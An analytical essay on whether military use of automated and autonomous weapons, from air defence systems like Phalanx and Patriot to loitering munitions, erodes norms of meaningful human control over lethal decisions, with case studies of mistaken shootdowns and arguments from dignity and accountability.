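# Whether battlefield precedents shift norms on delegating life-and-death decisions to AI

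## What it means to delegate a lethal decision, and how a norm can change

To delegate a lethal decision is to let a machine make a choice that a person would otherwise make, such as which target to strike. Armed forces have delegated parts of such decisions for decades, first in air defence, where crews have only seconds to react to an incoming missile, and more recently in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Does this use change what militaries, governments and the public accept? If so, does that change reach civilian life, where people also rely on software for life-and-death decisions?

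Governments disagree about whether to adopt a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots of 130 countries in favour and about a dozen opposed, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Days later, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026). But part of the dispute arises because people measure different things. Some point to a weapon already in service, others to the lack of a treaty or to an opinion poll, and they can all be right.

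### The steps of an attack

An attack on a single target consists of several steps. A person or machine has to find an object, identify it, select it from the possible targets, approve the attack, strike, and assess the result. Manufacturers describe their products in similar terms. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, quote Israel Aerospace Industries on its HAROP, a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself by diving into its target. The company lists searching, finding, identifying, attacking, destroying and damage assessment. The list omits selecting and approving, the two steps that most of the argument is about.

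Suppose an ammunition truck is driving along a road behind a front line. An attacker could use any of three systems to help destroy it: a remotely piloted drone, a decision-support system (software that proposes targets or options for a person to approve), or an autonomous weapon (which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it).

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon |
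|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew, watching video | Software, searching sensor data | Weapon |
| Identify | Crew | Software | Weapon |
| Select | Crew | Software proposes, officer can refuse | Weapon |
| Approve | Crew or commander | Officer | Nobody, for this particular truck |
| Strike | Crew fires | A separate unit fires | Weapon |
| Assess | Crew | Software, officer or both | Weapon, or people afterwards |

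The drone's crew is out of danger but still makes every decision. With the decision-support system, the officer's only remaining step is approval, and how much control that provides depends on what the officer can see and how much time they have. With the autonomous weapon, a commander gives approval earlier and in general terms, by authorising attacks on military trucks on a particular stretch of road for the next hour. No person is then in a position to notice if a truck the weapon targets is carrying a family.

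A single weapon can fit more than one of these categories. Bode and Huelss point out that many weapons have several modes of operation, such as the SGR-A1, a sentry robot that South Korea has used in the Korean Demilitarized Zone. In theory it can detect, select and fire on a person without human intervention, but it remains unclear how easily its operators could switch it to that mode. The labels therefore describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself, and buying or deploying one does not by itself show that anyone delegated a lethal decision.

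### The loop, and meaningful human control

The usual shorthand for these arrangements is "the loop", meaning the cycle of a single decision. Human Rights Watch, the campaigning organisation, set out the standard definitions in 2012. A human is in the loop if the weapon can apply force only on a person's command. A human is on the loop if the weapon selects and attacks targets under the supervision of someone who can override it, so it would strike the truck in twenty seconds unless the operator stopped it. A human is out of the loop if the weapon needs no human input. Human Rights Watch also counts an on-the-loop weapon as out of the loop when supervision is very limited, which matters a good deal in practice.

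In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, wants the US Department of Defense to drop this vocabulary. The first objection is that the answer depends on where one draws the loop. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop for driving the car but only on the loop for keeping the distance, even though the car and driver are the same in both cases. By the same reasoning, the commander who sends an autonomous weapon down the road is in the loop for the mission but out of it for the truck.

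A more serious fault, to my mind the decisive one, would be easy to miss from the definitions alone: the label sets no minimum.

A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is "in the loop," and DiNapoli remarks that a person asleep at the switch is too. DiNapoli draws on the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who list nine roles that all count as being in the loop, from correcting errors to being a "warm body" who keeps a job because the rule requires a human.

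The idea of a human in the loop also draws attention to the operator and away from the people who designed the system. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. In its first investigation, the Navy blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

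As a replacement, DiNapoli proposes meaningful human control, the standard that people must understand, direct and answer for each use of force. Supporters disagree about what it requires. Bode and Huelss cite a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey that runs from a person deliberating about a specific target, through a person choosing from a list that a program suggests, to a program selecting the target and giving a person limited time to veto it. Someone has to decide where on that scale control stops being meaningful, because the phrase itself does not specify it.

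*Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) says that people exercise agency over a system if they can understand it and reasonably foresee its effects in the setting, can deliberate and decide in time, and can act to affect how it operates. For the officer looking at the truck, that means knowing what the software's identification rests on, having time to doubt it, and being able to stop the strike by refusing. An officer who has every formal power can still fail to meet these conditions because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Automation bias also makes a record of near-total approval hard to interpret, because it could come from excellent software or from officers who have stopped checking its output.

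### What a norm is and how to see one

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors of a given kind, such as states. Researchers can observe a norm only indirectly, through the disapproval that follows a breach and the effort actors make to justify themselves. The paper gives the example of the United States explaining why it needed to keep land mines in South Korea, which it would not have had to do without a norm against mines.

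Evidence about a norm comes from three places: what armed forces do, what written rules require, and what people judge acceptable. These can move separately. Land mines are a case of rules moving while one power's practice stayed where it was. More than 120 states had put their names to the Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines by the end of 1997, and the United States refused to join. Armed drones went the other way. Bode and Huelss describe American drone strikes becoming routine in a grey zone of international law, with no rules written specifically for them, while 75 per cent of American voters in a 2013 poll approved of strikes on people and other targets thought to threaten the country. (A single poll gives a level of approval. It cannot show that the strikes raised it.)

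Scholars disagree about how much weight practice should carry. Finnemore and Sikkink separate the norm from the behaviour so that they can ask whether one affects the other. Bode and Huelss reply that norms also form in practice, as people develop, test and use a weapon, before any public debate. But if repeated use is itself the norm, then every battlefield precedent shifts norms by definition, and no evidence could count against the claim that precedents shift norms. The claim that practice comes first and then alters rules or judgements is more interesting, because it could turn out to be false.

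### How norms arise, and how one might erode

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a successful norm passes through three stages. In the first, advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade states to adopt it. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then campaigned for the protection of the wounded and of medical staff, which led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. If advocates persuade enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point, which rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted it. It also matters which states adopt it, since a ban on mines gains more from a country that makes them than from one that never did. In the second stage, a cascade, governments adopt the norm under pressure from other governments because they want legitimacy, conformity or esteem. In the third, the norm becomes a habit that professionals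 learn in training and hardly anyone discusses.

Votes for women followed this course. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did in the next twenty years. Many norms never get that far, including temperance, although many of the same people organised both campaigns. Finnemore and Sikkink also admit that scholars had no theory of why tipping happens and could not predict when it would.

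Their account describes how norms emerge, so recognising erosion means looking for the reverse of the signs it describes. A government that breaks a norm and denies it, or pleads special circumstances, still acknowledges the norm. Erosion begins when governments stop hiding or excusing the conduct and others stop objecting. Silence alone proves little, because it also occurs when a norm has become pure habit. It suggests that the norm is strong if nobody is breaking it, but that the norm has gone if many are.

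Before autonomous weapons, people selected targets because no machine could. It is unclear how far this practice reflected a shared standard and how far it reflected the limits of technology. Some of what looks like the erosion of an established norm may therefore be the first debate about what the norm should be.

### Coming first, being cited, and causing

To say that one use of force "set a precedent" for another can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the earlier use came first. A stronger claim is that someone cited it as a model or an excuse. The strongest is that it caused the later change, which otherwise would not have happened, or would have happened at a different time or in a different form.

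The history of women's suffrage shows that when one country adopts a norm before another, it has not necessarily influenced the other. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote before Britain and the United States did, but pressure from domestic suffrage organisations is enough to explain the later adoptions. Before 1930, no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure of this kind. After 1930, countries adopted it without such pressure, which makes the case for influence from abroad much stronger.

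Citation is easier to document, and precedents can be cited for restraint as readily as for permission. Bode and Huelss note that in a 2016 paper China supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, modeled on the preemptive ban on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) also draws on earlier treaties to argue for a new one. Ten years after China's paper, no such protocol exists, so a precedent can be cited prominently without having any effect.

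### Civilian decisions, and three views

Civilian life-and-death delegation means letting a machine make a choice, outside armed conflict, on which someone's life depends. Policing is the closest case to the military one. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons will probably appear in law enforcement as well as in war. In emergency triage, the choice is whom to save, as when software ranks patients and the hospital gives its last intensive-care bed to the patient ranked first. A self-driving car can kill someone by braking too late, even though nobody intends harm.

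Carry-over is a change in civilian norms or practice that would not have happened without the military precedent. This is hard to establish, because civilian norms can also change for other reasons. According to DiNapoli, adaptive cruise control began in 1992 as a system that only warned the driver. Carmakers gradually added control of the throttle and brakes, so drivers gave up a safety-critical judgement in stages, and military precedent isn't needed to explain why. Cheaper sensors and better software could likewise lead armies and hospitals to delegate more decisions at the same time without either having learned from the other.

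There are three main views of how battlefield use affects the norm against delegating lethal decisions to AI. Bode and Huelss argue that repeated use sets the standard, as what armed forces find efficient gradually becomes what they and others regard as right. A second view is that the norm survives, because the conviction behind the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) is strong enough that visible use provokes resistance and strengthens the norm. A third is that acceptance depends on results and threat, so people tolerate delegation where it seems to protect their own side or match an enemy, and turn against it where it fails.

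## The view that repeated use sets the standard, and the case of air defence

The international relations scholars Bode and Huelss think that research on norms has focused too much on public debate. By the time a debate about a weapon starts, the people who work with it usually have settled ideas about what is normal. Ruigrok's interview with Bode, *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (2026), gives the example of land mines, which armies laid for decades before any convention dealt with them.

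### Procedures that define principles

Bode and Huelss separate fundamental norms from procedural ones. A fundamental norm concerns what is lawful or morally right, such as respect for human rights. A procedural norm concerns what works inside an organisation, which for an armed force means speed, obedience to orders, survival and defeating the enemy. Bode and Huelss think procedural norms also shape fundamental ones, whereas scholars have mostly treated procedures as ways of carrying out principles.

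A government might accept the principle that a person must control every use of force, but that principle does not specify how many seconds the person needs or what the screen should show. Engineers and instructors decide both, largely for reasons of efficiency. Twenty years later, an official who has to explain what "human control" means will define it by what crews already do.

Efficiency tends to favour autonomous weapons, because a weapon that has to send data to a distant operator and wait for an answer is slower than one that doesn't, and an enemy can jam the link. Bode and Huelss expect that once one armed force gains this advantage, others will follow. But they also note that armed forces are built around control and dislike giving it up, and the US military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them. The theory doesn't predict which tendency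 will prevail in a given service.

Custom becomes international law only when states act consistently and also believe that the law requires or permits what they do, so repeated use alone does not create a legal obligation. Bode and Huelss concede that the practice around drones and autonomous weapons falls far short of this test, and for that reason they distinguish norms from law in their book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022). They argue that use creates a status quo, and that anyone who wants a stricter standard then has to argue against it.

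What people are used to can still differ from what they think is right. Bode, in *Practice based and public deliberative normativity*, calls these normality and normativity, and holds that practices shape both. The effect on normality is easy to believe, but people can get used to something without approving of it, as commuters do with late trains. Showing that a practice has changed what people think is right therefore takes evidence beyond the practice itself, such as officials defending it when someone challenges it.

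### From emergency measure to standard

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, apply the theory to air defence, where machines have had a part in firing decisions for longer than anywhere else. Their account begins in 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-supplied missiles that flew low over the water. People could not handle such an attack, and navies worried that their defences reacted too slowly. The United States responded with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. It entered service around 1980 with a narrow role as the last defence of a ship already under attack.

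The operator's role shrinks gradually, as each upgrade passes another task to the software without anybody deciding to remove the person. Operators who used to run engagements now watch them. They have little to do for hours, then a few seconds to overrule a process they have not been following. When the system hits the wrong aircraft, officials tend to blame the operator or the training, so the division of work between operator and software stays the same. After several decades, this arrangement is standard practice in air defence in at least 89 countries. Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons concentrate on future technology and leave out existing systems. Bode and Watts argue that, by doing so, the diplomats tacitly accept the amount of control that operators of those systems have.

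The evidence for these steps is uneven. There is good evidence that the operator's role has shrunk, mixed evidence that crews are blamed, and little evidence that anyone has come to regard the result as right.

### How Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot divide the work

Air defence systems generally have two modes. In manual mode, an operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system detects a target, compares it with limits that people set beforehand, and fires if the target falls within them, while the operator watches and can abort.

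Phalanx is the simplest case, because in automatic mode it does everything from search to firing within those limits. Aegis, a much larger system, links a warship's radars, computers and weapons. It can follow more than a hundred objects at once, and shows the crew a numbered track for each with its speed and altitude. It can run automatically in some circumstances. In the 1980s it could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so the crew had to.

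Patriot, the US Army's long-range system, relies more on software to identify targets. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and the software sorts them into aircraft, ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radars) by how they fly and where they came from. In semi-automatic mode, the two operators in the command module decide whether to fire, with advice from the software. In automatic mode, once they have set the battery to "ready", it can fire with no further action from them, and they have a few seconds to stop it.

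Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system of this type uses lethal fire, but nobody has defined the phrase. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades at the US Army Research Laboratory, thinks the Army can meet the requirement with little more than a "warm body" at the console.

### The seconds available

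On a ship whose last defence is a short-range missile system, the time left for a human decision can be calculated. Bode and Watts put the reach of such systems at around 15 kilometres, and the response time of many of them, from detection to engagement in automatic mode, at about six seconds. As an illustration, the radar might detect an incoming missile at 15 kilometres, the ship might have to hit it at least 3 kilometres away, and the interceptor might need five seconds to fly that far. The time left for a human decision would then be the time the missile takes to cover 12 kilometres, minus eleven seconds for the system's response and the interceptor's flight.

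| Incoming threat | Time to cover 12 km | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| One missile at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound | 40 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Four such missiles at once | 40 seconds | About 7 seconds each |
| One missile at 900 metres per second | 13 seconds | About 2 seconds |
| One missile at 1,100 metres per second | 11 seconds | None |

An operator with twenty-nine seconds can check a second screen and ask a colleague, but one with two seconds has time only to press a button. A rule that a person must approve every launch treats both cases the same, which is why Bode and Watts say that approval can shrink to a very brief chance to veto. Against the fast missile, the important decision comes earlier, when somebody switches the system to automatic and accepts whatever its settings will treat as a threat.

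### What the 2021 study did and found

Bode and Watts catalogued twenty-eight air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. Eleven are short-range weapons such as Phalanx, eleven are wider-area systems such as Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome, and six are ballistic missile defences such as Aegis. They recorded each system's history, upgrades and automated functions. Where they could find figures, they also noted its reaction time and how many targets it could handle at once, as rough measures of how much a person can still contribute. They then examined in detail four systems that had shot down aircraft by mistake.

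Bode and Watts found that automation in air defence systems had grown in small steps through successive upgrades. Several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir, react in about six seconds. Russia's S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at a time. Bode and Watts call the resulting human control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators don't have time to deliberate about what they are told to supervise, and the word "control" now means less than it did when gunners aimed by hand.

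The catalogue draws on public sources: manufacturers' brochures, ministry fact sheets, think-tank reports and the press. Sellers may exaggerate what a weapon can do by itself and ministries may play it down, so Bode and Watts call their entries indicative. A bigger limitation is that crews' operating rules are mostly secret, so the catalogue shows that a system has an automatic mode but not how often it is used. Not every upgrade weakens the operator's role. The French Crotale now has an infrared camera that, according to its manufacturer, lets the crew tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which they could not do from a dot on a radar screen.

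These weapons mostly shoot at missiles, rockets, drones and aircraft. A machine that destroys a missile kills nobody, and a navy that accepts such a machine has not agreed to one that selects people as targets. *Meaning-less Human Control* replies in part that the list of targets has grown. Phalanx can now fire at small boats, and Russia's export agency advertises an upgraded naval gun, the AK-630M-2, for use against troops on shore. But Bode and Watts rely mainly on the fact that aircraft have people in them, and on what happened when crews and machines together misidentified the target.

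### Iran Air 655, 1988

In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, after the ship's captain had watched the jet approach and held fire. The United States then gave its captains in the region more freedom to shoot first. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board.

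The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. Aegis tracked the airliner and correctly showed it climbing. But it also automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131. The old number went to an American jet landing on a carrier, so anyone who then asked about 4474 would have been asking about the wrong aircraft.

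The captain did not know about the change. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain it was descending. When it did not answer their radio warnings, they took the silence as a sign of hostility, although its pilot was probably not listening on those channels. The officer responsible for air threats did not check the altitude on the display. The captain decided to fire four minutes after the airliner first appeared on radar.

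Another American ship nearby, the frigate USS Sides, received the same radar data over a link but had no Aegis system. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane.

The Pentagon's investigation concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and that stress had probably contributed to the crew's mistakes. The Navy followed with a seven-year research project, and designers altered the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error.

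This accident fits poorly with a theory about delegation, because people made the identification and the decision, and they had minutes rather than seconds. An advocate of automation could cite it too, since the ship's system had the correct altitude. Bode and Watts use it to argue that a complicated system can leave a person in charge and still make that person worse at the job. The comparison with the Sides gives this argument some support, though the crew of the Vincennes was also in a gunfight at the time.

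### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew in all. A third battery locked its radar on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery and destroyed it. The shootdowns were two of Patriot's eleven engagements in the campaign.

The Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria for that category were based on the many such missiles in use around the world, although the crew needed to guard only against Iraq's, and the friendly jet met them. The system also sent an electronic query to identify the jet as friend or foe but got no reply, and the British inquiry listed the Tornado's identification equipment among the factors in the loss. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly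 and trust the system, and the 22-year-old second lieutenant who decided to launch had just finished that training. Bode and Watts give less detail about the F-18, but they name misclassification as a major factor in both losses. They also quote a reporter who was with Patriot crews and saw their screens show ballistic missiles that did not exist.

Patriot crews trusted the system because of its reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army used it in automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles. Officials credited it with destroying 79 per cent of those fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put the figure below 9 per cent, but by then the reputation was established. In the twelve years between the wars, the Army cut the training of Patriot operators and the experience it required of them. This is one of the clearest cases in the study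 of an earlier use changing later conduct, although the Army was responding to a success that had largely not happened.

Reviewers also found that the Army had known about the weaknesses. The identification system had performed badly in many exercises, and a Pentagon advisory board wrote that it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The Army Research Laboratory criticised the designers for automating functions without enough regard for the effect on operators, and the Army for blind faith in technology.

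Training afterwards was slightly longer but similar in kind, and new rules required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before engaging a target. According to Hawley, these rules "took Patriot out of the fight", because a crew facing a ballistic missile has no time to ask.

Bode and Watts mention the second change only in a footnote, but it deserves more attention. The Army put a person back into the decision to fire, even though this seriously reduced the system's military usefulness, and the rule was still in force when Bode and Watts wrote. If failures leave the arrangement intact and repetition makes it normal, we would expect the Army to have kept automatic fire and blamed the lieutenant. Training fits their account better, since a later series of tests that might have led to an overhaul did not go as planned and changed little.

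### Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew fired two missiles from a Russian-made Tor-M1 system at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier Iran had attacked two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in response to the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran's air defences were at their highest level of alert, and commanders had repeatedly warned their crews that cruise missiles were on the way.

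The Tor-M1 is a vehicle-mounted system that usually works without a connection to the wider radar network. It detected the airliner at short range and did not show the crew all the civil traffic over the city. The operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and asked for authorisation to fire, but jamming or heavy network traffic blocked the message. With about ten seconds to decide, the operator fired.

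It remains unclear whether the system was in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts infer that it was in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused the two. If they are right, the system gave its operator only a radar contact and very little time to decide, and the operator, who was frightened, mistook the airliner for a missile.

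Iran first denied that a missile had hit the aircraft. It then admitted the shootdown and attributed it to human error, which its foreign minister blamed on "U.S. adventurism". Bode and Watts, writing a year later, describe no change to the equipment or procedures. Of the three cases, this one best fits their description of how blame falls on the person at the bottom of the chain of command.

The accidents show that a person can hold the formal authority to decide but lack the information, practice or time to use it, and that automation can contribute to all three problems. They do not show machines taking over the decision to kill. The time available was four minutes on the Vincennes, about one minute for the Tornado and ten seconds in Tehran, and only the last is close to machine speed. The accidents also cannot show how often operators are unable to use their authority, because Bode and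 Watts chose prominent failures and nobody has published a count of how often an operator stopped a wrong shot. Their remaining case, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, in which a Buk missile killed 298 people over eastern Ukraine in 2014, adds little on this point because no one has established how the missile crew was operating the launcher.

### Whether silence amounts to consent

The evidence for the last step in the process, where treaty talks pass over existing systems, is partly what diplomats do not say, and their silence is consistent with several explanations. They may leave Phalanx out because they think its operators have enough control, because they do not object to machines that shoot down missiles, or because they fear that the countries that own such weapons would leave the talks.

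A statement is better evidence, and Bode and Watts cite one from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In its 2020 answers to common questions about the treaty it wants, the campaign wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to "function within the bounds of meaningful human control". If even such committed opponents of autonomous weapons accept a few seconds to veto an engagement as meaningful control, existing practice has plausibly influenced their idea of what control requires.

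However, the Campaign exempted these systems because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, aim at munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. A weapon that searched a town for fighters would fail the first two conditions even if it met the third. These reasons therefore don't justify extending the exemption to the weapons that worry most governments. Bode and Watts would answer that an override is hardly an override if a person has only six seconds to use it. That is a good argument against the third reason, but it doesn't change the fact that these systems aim at munitions rather than people.

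### Whether the theory could be wrong

When governments leave a weapon alone after long use, practice has set the norm, but practice also comes first when they ban a weapon in response to its long use. Bode and Huelss give examples of the second pattern in their book. States regulated submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons only after using them in war, whereas they banned blinding lasers before any were fully operational. They use the comparison to show the different effects that practice can have on norms. A weapon's long use therefore does not show whether governments will accept it or ban it.

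A narrower version of this view could be refuted. It would predict that, unless someone deliberately intervenes, operators will have less time and information after each upgrade, and governments will call whatever remains adequate. The Patriot rule of 2003 shows that such intervention does happen. But a British parliamentary answer from 2014 fits the prediction about governments. Lord Astor of Hever said that in British operations a human assesses every target and authorises every weapons release, even with Phalanx, which finds its own targets. He did not say how long the human has to do this.

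Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, comes close to this version. Governments have endorsed human control or oversight in several international declarations, so the written principle has become stronger over the same decades in which practice loosened. Bode argues that this happened because the declarations leave open what quality of control is enough, and practice has filled the gap with a low standard. That standard built up unintentionally from many separate decisions about design and use. Bode thinks governments can still reverse this if they state openly what they want the human to achieve, such as catching errors, slowing the process down or having someone to hold responsible.

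The same paper extends the argument to decision-support systems and to loitering munitions, which are circling weapons such as the HAROP. At least fifteen armed forces have loitering munitions. The anti-personnel models that Bode and Watts examined can stay in the air for between fifteen minutes and six hours, so the situation on the ground may change a good deal after launch. Many seem to have a dormant ability to attack without approval.

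One of them, the Turkish Kargu-2, drew attention when a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used it in 2020 to attack without human supervision. Its manufacturer, STM, had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", but after the report it insisted that an operator performs the whole mission. Bode takes the episode as a sign of how uncertain human control over these weapons has become, though STM's denial is also a sign that the norm of human control still had some force.

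Newer weapons therefore show the same weakness in human control that air defence showed earlier, but air defence may not have caused it. The demand for speed and the arrival of cheaper sensors could have produced the same result without Phalanx, and Bode does not cite a designer or a ministry that justified a loitering munition by pointing to an air defence system. The evidence supports the view that air defence came first, and the Campaign's answer contains something close to a citation of it as a precedent. Ruigrok reports that Bode also fears a "slippery slope" in which people who accept weak human control in war come to accept it in policing, welfare and employment, though this has not yet been shown.

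In notes for UN talks in Geneva in June 2026, Bode (2026) calls formal authority that a person cannot really use "nominal human control". The proposed remedies would let operators check a system's output against other sources, challenge it, and report back to its designers. Armed forces would also keep records that carry known problems up the chain of command. These measures might well have helped in the Tornado case, where the crew that fired had a minute and had never learned that the identification system was unreliable. They would not help a crew with two seconds, whose only real choice is when to switch to automatic and within what limits.

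Bode also notes that the draft text before the CCW's expert group now contains specific measures on human judgement and control, which seem meant to keep that control from becoming nominal. In 2021 Bode and Watts complained that diplomats were overlooking this problem.

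## The view that the line holds and visible use strengthens it

Armies fired poison gas at each other for more than three years of the First World War, and in 1925 most of the states that had done so signed a ban on using it. Repeated use had not made gas a normal weapon. Some people put machines that decide to kill human beings in the same class as gas. They think armed forces can violate the moral limit on these weapons without weakening it, and they expect visible violations to harden opinion against them.

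This view combines two claims. The first is that the reasons for the limit do not depend on how well the weapons work. The second is a prediction that people will support the limit more strongly when they see such weapons in action. The claims need separate support because the reasons could be sound even if the prediction is wrong.

### Dignity and accountability

In 2017 the International Committee of the Red Cross brought together independent experts to discuss whether ethics requires human control over weapons. Its report, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), sets out the argument from dignity, which holds that it matters how people die as well as whether they die, and that this includes how the decision to kill them is made.

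An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a target profile, a general description such as a heat signature, a shape or a way of moving. If the profile describes human beings, the weapon kills people because they fit it, and nobody has considered them as individuals. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit with years of humanitarian work in Nigeria, objects in *The machines must not choose who dies* that whoever authorised the weapon never has to face the killing. On this argument, the killing is just as wrong if the dead were soldiers and lawful targets, and even if the weapon never makes a mistake.

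But a gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider each person in it either, and deliberation by the killer doesn't help the dead. The ICRC's report also gives the main opposing argument, that precise and reliable machines might do less harm. Anyone who judges weapons by results will ask how many more civilian deaths are acceptable for the sake of having a human consider each killing. Defenders can reply that the gunner at least decided that attacking this trench at this moment justified the deaths. That is a strong argument against a weapon that roams for hours looking for people, but a weaker one when the comparison is with an artillery crew that fires at a map square and knows as little about who is there as the commander of an autonomous weapon would.

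The dignity argument does have a practical advantage. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) criticise the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots for relying on the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. Better software could answer that objection, and every strike on the right target would weaken it. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, because technical fixes do less to undermine it. This makes it the objection most likely to outlast years of successful use.

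Accountability is a related worry. In the ammunition truck example, the commander who sent the weapon down the road did not choose that truck, and the programmers who wrote the target profile did not know about the road. If the weapon kills a family in a similar truck, each of them can truthfully say they did not decide to attack it. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, thought this might be reason enough to reject the weapons. Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes his warning that there may be no way to devise an adequate system of legal accountability.

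Lawyers could close part of the gap with a rule. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026) treats every strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. That identifies someone to hold responsible, but the commander needs a great deal of foresight. In the ICRC's example, a weapon set to hit utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC therefore wants to confine autonomous weapons to plainly military objects, such as tanks and radars, and to places without civilians.

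So accountability supports strict limits, but it doesn't rule the weapons out as dignity does, because a government could simply accept the liability.

### The public conscience

The Martens clause gives these moral arguments some basis in law. The clause, which first appeared in the Hague Conventions of 1899, provides that where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants keep the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". A government therefore cannot argue that a weapon is lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. In 2018 Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons would breach both parts of the clause and that states should ban them in advance.

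Some lawyers treat the clause as a binding test of whether a weapon is lawful, while others treat it as an ethical guideline. The ICRC does not settle the dispute, but it points out that moral condemnation has repeatedly come before legal bans. It called gas weapons "barbaric" in 1918 and wrote of "landmine carnage" in the 1990s.

The clause may not hold the line, because it can carry public conviction into law but can't maintain that conviction. The evidence of public conscience consists largely of opinion polls and official statements. If people get used to autonomous weapons, the polls will change and the clause will protect less.

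### Why the Red Cross singles out weapons that target people

The ICRC asks for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot understand or predict, and on those that target human beings directly, which it calls anti-personnel systems. It would allow other autonomous weapons under strict limits.

The legal case for the anti-personnel ban rests on how quickly a person's status can change. The law forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering, wounded or unconscious. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look much like one about to raise a rifle and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France treat it as surrender while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. Swarms of autonomous anti-personnel weapons might kill everyone who tried to surrender, and the law prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be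 no survivors. This argument depends on what software can recognise, so it is less durable than the argument from dignity.

The ICRC adds that the ban would fit current military practice. Armed forces typically aim autonomous weapons at missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and almost always with an operator who can intervene, so here the argument from practice supports restraint. But the ICRC, the best-known defender of the line, does not expect it to hold on its own. It warns in the same paper that armed forces are loosening their limits on where they use these weapons and what they target, and that without a treaty the new patterns "may become difficult to reverse".

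### How weapon taboos form

A weapon taboo is a shared revulsion strong enough to stop people from using a weapon that would help them. The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why states had often held back from using chemical and nuclear weapons. The obvious rival explanation is fear of retaliation, which is often cited as the reason Hitler did not use gas on a large scale in battle. In response, Tannenwald points to wars in which the United States faced opponents without nuclear weapons, including Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. American leaders held back in those wars even though retaliation in kind was not the main danger.

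Price emphasises that people came to see gas as different in kind from other weapons. In 1899, before armies had made much use of shells filled with asphyxiating gas, governments promised not to fire them, so the gas attacks of the First World War broke an existing promise. Opponents called gas uncivilised, which gave governments that wanted to count as civilised a reason to avoid it. Rosert and Sauer describe a technique that Price calls grafting, in which campaigners link a new weapon to one that people already condemn. Campaigners against cluster munitions, for example, called them landmines in all but name. Owuamanam does the same with poison, arguing that states banned it because nobody who uses it can predict or limit whom it kills.

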